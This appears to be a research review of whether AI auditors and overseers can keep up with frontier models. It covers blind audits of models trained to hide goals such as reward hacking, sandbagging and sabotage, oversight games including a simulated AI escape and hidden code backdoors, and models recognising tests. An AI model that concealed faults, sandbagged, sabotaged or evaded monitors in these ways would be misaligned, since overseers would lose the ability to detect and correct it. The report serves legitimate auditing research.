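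Anthropic's published principles for Claude say that it should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model reliably did so, it would not matter whether it recognised a test. Auditors would still need some cases that the model did not recognise to confirm this, and outside auditors with only black-box access would have to rely on the developer to identify those cases.

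## Whether auditors can keep up with more capable models

Capable models are harder to audit partly because they can recognise tests. People, and the older models they use as tools, might also lose the ability to judge a system more capable than they are. The organisations that do audits might also have too little time, access and staff to do them properly. More money and better contracts could ease a shortage of time or staff fairly quickly, but a loss of the ability to judge might have no solution, so it matters which problem there is more evidence for.

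### Blind audits of models with a planted fault

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model may have missed something, and usually nobody can tell. Researchers therefore test auditors by planting a fault in a model and asking a team to find it without being told what the fault is. The best-known test of this kind is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to pursue and conceal a goal of reward hacking, which means earning high marks in training without doing what the developer wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden goal.

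Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a team that has learned the answer can't try again. AI auditors avoid both problems because researchers can restart them from the same point as often as they like. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent working alone solved the same puzzle in 13% of attempts and tended to stick to its first idea. When the company ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this puzzle while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

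*AuditBench* covered a wider range of faults. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to disclose it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, trying to find its hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with its best tool, which used a second AI model to write varied prompts.

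The scoring was generous, since a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and had to stop investigating after writing somewhat under 20,000 words. A stronger auditor with a higher word limit would probably have done better.

Success rates also varied widely between the models. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained them. Nobody knows which group a frontier model with a real fault would resemble.

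Auditors do better when a model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's usual audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work openly. A researcher working with an AI agent correctly classified all five within two hours. Working alone, the agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs.

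The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two saboteurs, but lost it when summarising thousands of transcripts. On average, those two also scored no worse than the harmless models. The researcher succeeded by reading the individual transcripts that had scored worst. But the harmless models in this test were unusually erratic, and Treutlein and colleagues write that the agent would have caught all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the better-behaved model that Anthropic was selling at the time.

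The least encouraging result comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Its audit team had to identify which models were concealing their abilities, and it classified only one of five correctly, then two of five once it could also train them. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5. But the people who prepared the models were trying to fool the auditors, so the result applies more to audits of a dishonest developer than to ordinary audits.

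### What deeper access adds

These studies complicate Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access. In Anthropic's experiments, tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to finding the hidden goal. In *AuditBench*, tools that read or altered a model's internals never did as well as the best prompting tools. The white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the two groups that had learned most thoroughly not to confess.

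Extra tools can do harm by distracting the auditor. Some made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditing agent spent its time on these false leads instead of questioning the model. It also neglected tools that worked, never trying a simpler version of the most successful tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. How much access helps seems to depend on how well the auditor uses it.

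The two sets of results are compatible, because *AuditBench* didn't let its agent search the training data, and that may have been the more valuable kind of access in Anthropic's experiments. Some of the successful prompting tools also need closer control over a model's input than an ordinary customer may get, so auditors with access only to the public product would be unable to use them. If a developer will grant only one additional kind of access, the evidence weakly favours access to the training data. But that evidence comes largely from a single model with a planted goal, and a fault that arose by accident might leave no obvious trace in the data.

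### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

None of those audits systematically varied how capable the auditor was relative to the model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) did so using games in which one AI model acts as the overseer and another tries to defeat it.

They rated the models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess and converts the gap between two players' ratings into each player's chance of winning. A player rated D points below its opponent wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)). That chance is 50% when the ratings are equal, 36% at a gap of 100 points, about 9% at 400, and about 1% at 800.

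Those chances apply to an even game, and oversight is rarely even, since catching a cheat may be easier or harder than cheating. Engels and colleagues therefore rated each model separately as an overseer and as an opponent, and compared both ratings with the model's general ability. For general ability, they used the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill in each role to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play at all, then rise with general ability, and flatten again once more ability no longer helped, as in noughts and crosses.

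The table gives their estimates of how often oversight would succeed if the model being overseen were 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success | Who gains more from greater ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | The overseer |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | 13.5% | The overseer |
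| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% | The opponent |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% | The overseer |

These figures come from lines fitted to the results of many games, not from a direct count of wins at that gap. They also assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of five steps, each with a 90% chance of success, would succeed only 59% of the time.

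The estimate for Debate is the highest of the four but the least impressive, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In the other three games, an overseer this far behind would usually lose, and the rates fall further as the gap widens.

However, in three of the four games, greater ability helped the overseer more than its opponent. If auditors' tools improve as fast as the models they examine, oversight in games like these should become easier. The exception, Backdoor Code, is also the closest of the four to work that AI agents now do every day. Stronger models won that game more often because more of their sabotaged programs worked, but the faults they hid were no harder to spot.

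Games may be a poor guide to audits, which may be easier in some ways and harder in others. The researchers told the opponents to behave as adversaries, whereas a model under audit may not be trying to deceive anyone. Auditors can also repeat a test, search records and interview staff. But an auditor often doesn't know what kind of fault to look for, while a judge in a debate knows which question to answer. Not knowing what to look for was the main difficulty for the agent in *AuditBench*. Engels and colleagues add that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out, and that people would have found many of the hidden code faults obvious.

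The models in the study are also old, and stronger models might improve more in one role than in the other. How far the results apply to audits depends mainly on the gap between the auditors' tools and the models they examine, and nobody seems to have measured that gap.

### How long an outside evaluation gets

Developers of general-purpose AI can sign an EU code of practice to show that they are complying with the AI Act. The code treats 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most outside evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025.

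Evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious faults, but they usually don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, or repeat tests that went wrong. So a short evaluation is likely to miss whatever is new about a model. This is a serious weakness when each generation can do things the last one couldn't.

Developers now release models so often that even a four-week evaluation takes up a large part of the time between releases. The US government approved GPT-5.6 for broad release on 8 July 2026, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by the end of September, at most 12 weeks later. Four weeks is at least a third of that interval. A thorough investigation can take longer. By the time the UK AI Security Institute published its analysis of how Claude Mythos 5 behaved in July, it could include two newer Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

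Counting releases somewhat overstates auditors' work, because a small update needs less testing than a new model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for minor updates, with deeper access for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. But somebody still has to test an update to find out whether it is minor. Longer evaluations cause delay, and a developer may also change the model so much during the 20 days that the evaluators end up testing something different from what it releases.

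Until recently, outside evaluators also tended to arrive late, testing only the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. As an evaluator, Apollo would get more work if companies accepted this argument, but the dates of the incident support it.

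### The shortage of auditors

Evidence about staffing is thinner, because nobody appears to have published a count of people qualified to audit a frontier developer. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo believes that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and that any role without a counterpart goes unaudited. He also says that even a million documents are useless to auditors, who need access to people above all.

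Chiodo's first requirement may be too strict, since accountants audit banks without matching them role for role. But AI auditors lack the agreed standards that accountants have, as Krywko also notes. They therefore have to rely more on personal expertise, which makes experienced people harder to replace.

An industry body, a think tank and an auditor all describe outside testing of AI models as immature or limited. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, calls outside assessment of frontier models "relatively nascent". The think tank IAPS writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that Apollo, METR and the US government's testing centre all lack the time and access for rigorous tests. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly learn. It argues that a specialist firm can still develop expertise in one kind of risk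 and use it at several companies, though this depends on several companies letting it in.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. In the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of Apollo's staff will spend four months inside the company. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to judge how much weight to give a clean result.

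Six people for four months is far more access than a week before release. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo's access is "scoped" to agreed areas. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

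### What companies do with the findings

The weight companies give to findings may be a bigger problem than the supply of auditors. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluations of frontier models by government institutes, academics and testing organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. That is about 11 a month, so outsiders were producing plenty of evidence despite limited time and access.

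Of the 1,120 findings in those reports, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. Policymakers had taken up 40 of a slightly larger group of 211 adverse findings, but only one of these cases involved binding action.

The study counted a response only if the company described it publicly and linked it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a fault would count as having done nothing, so companies probably acted on more than the remaining 14%. Some findings may also have concerned models that the developer was about to replace. But a company that fixes a fault because of an outside report has little reason to hide the fix and could get good publicity by announcing it, so unannounced fixes probably don't fully explain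 the low figure.

### Whether better models help the auditors

Optimists can point out that auditors' tools improve whenever the models do. An AI agent can hold hundreds of test conversations at once, which no team of people could do. One of Anthropic's agents uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours this way, although a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged. Another agent writes tests for a particular behaviour, and in 88% of runs its test correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it.

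AI can also help fix what auditors find. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude worked without human direction to train other models to do better on public tests of common failures such as deception and flattery. Anthropic hopes automation will let safety research keep pace with AI development. But training a model to score better on a test makes its score weaker evidence of safety, so auditors would need different tests to confirm the gains.

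Some newer models seem to behave better. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often in the UK institute's simulations, though they may have recognised some of the tests. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Better behaviour doesn't necessarily make auditing easier, because a rarer fault takes more tests to find.

Outside auditors may not have access to the strongest models. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, so an auditor who was not among them would have had to examine it with a weaker model. Overseers in the games did badly in that situation. A developer's own auditors can use its strongest model, but that model may have the same blind spots as the closely related models it is used to audit.

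The data so far support the complaint about time and access much more than the claim that auditors are losing the ability to judge stronger models. Outside evaluators have had about a quarter of the time that the EU's code recommends, and developers could give them more at any time. The blind audits show that auditors often miss faults that a model has learned to conceal, but they don't show that auditors miss more with each generation of models. The rise from 13% to 42% came from pooling many runs on the same puzzle, and the 58% comes from a different test, so these rates aren't evidence that auditors are improving either. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and their investigating agent, so anyone could repeat *AuditBench* with each new generation of AI as the auditor. They could also plant the same 14 behaviours in newer models to see whether the behaviours become harder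 to find.
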